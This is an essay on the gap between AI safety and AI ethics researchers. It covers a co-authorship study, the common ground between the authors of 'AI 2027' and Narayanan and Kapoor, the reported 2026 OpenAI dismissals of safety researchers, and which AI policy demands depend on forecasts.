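AI safety and AI ethics researchers still seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two groups, so the connection depends on a few people, and removing a small number of them from the map left the groups much more separate.

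The 80% figure should be compared with what chance would produce. If the two communities were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one community. If one had 70% of the researchers, the figure would be 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. People also tend to write with colleagues who study the same subject, so some separation is normal in any science. The dependence on a few connecting people is more worrying, since a few job changes could cut the link. Co-authorship is also a poor guide to political agreement, since people can agree politically without writing papers together.

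The best evidence that people can agree in this way is an essay written by opponents. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, and a group of forecasters released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people. The researcher Nicholas Carlini brought writers from both groups together, and that November they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The essay grew out of a workshop where participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

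| Question | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do virtually everything people can? | Median guesses of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | People will do many jobs better for at least 50 years |
| Would automated AI research transform the world quickly? | Yes | No, because the outside world would slow it down |
| Should independent auditors examine the leading developers? | Yes | Yes |
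| Should whistleblowers have stronger protection? | Yes | Yes |
| Should current AI control critical systems on its own? | No | No |

They also made near-term forecasts. They expected AI to outscore experts on most existing tests within a few years, which is already happening, and they expected that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. Their shared demands don't depend on the second forecast, which looks doubtful after the Riemann proof a year later, although a mathematician guided that work.

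The main objection to such agreements is that they may achieve little. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on auditing, transparency or protection for outside researchers. Agreement among experts evidently isn't enough, and a demand without opponents may also lack active supporters. The *Asterisk* group was also narrow. Its members all regard AI as at least as important as the internet, so their agreement gives little indication of whether Bender, who calls the technology a con, could join it.

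Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend competition among developers and the open release of models, because it is safer for many defenders to have good tools than for a few companies to keep them secret. They admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so someone who expects one soon would be foolish to agree with this recommendation.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with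 METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The case resembles Gebru's departure from Google almost six years earlier. Each company said the dispute was about procedure, the researchers said it was about what they had found or wanted to say, and outsiders could not see enough of the record to decide. In 2020 Bender feared a chilling effect on ethics research, and in 2026 the three wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Gebru's paper was about bias and cost, while Korbak and his colleagues worked on dangers that she tends to regard as hype, but they all needed an employer that would let them report unwelcome results.

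A law could serve both groups by protecting employees who take evidence of danger to a regulator or an approved evaluator. The *Asterisk* article also proposes "safe harbours", which would protect outside researchers who test a product in good faith. Lawmakers would have to say what information employees may share and with whom, since companies have legitimate secrets, some of which would help an attacker. They would not have to decide whether bias or extinction is the greater risk, or which side told the truth about October's firings.

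### Demands that need a forecast

The policies in this debate differ in how much anyone has to know about future AI before supporting them.

| Demand | Forecast needed |
|---|---|
| Developers document their training data | None |
| Companies pay for the harm their systems do | None for the rule, though insurers need one to set a price |
| Outsiders test systems before and after release | None |
| The law protects researchers who report problems | None |
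| Developers release their models openly | Whether AI will become too powerful to control |
| Developers pause the training of larger models | What the next models will do, and whether the time gained will help |
| Governments retrain workers or introduce a basic income | Which jobs will go, and when |

The demands at the top are close to what Gebru has asked for since *Datasheets for Datasets*, and she can press them without answering any question about superintelligence. They do have other difficulties. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that liability works badly when nobody can prove what caused a harm, and that it can discourage useful products.

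Governments can make some of the other policies depend less on forecasts by tying them to measurements. Unemployment insurance already works this way, because it pays people who have lost their jobs and costs little if few people do. A retraining programme could expand automatically when employment in an occupation falls by a set amount, and a rule could require a developer to stop if a model fails a particular safety test. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to provide this kind of measurement by turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to have large effects in a given field.

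Waiting for evidence instead of acting on forecasts only works if the response is faster than the problem. If a government needs two years to set up a retraining programme and the figures arrive only six months before the programme is needed, it has to begin eighteen months before it sees them. Marcus thinks that the world needs a treaty on AI and that treaties tend to take a decade. A government that wants one in force by 2036 would have to open negotiations now, based on a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then.
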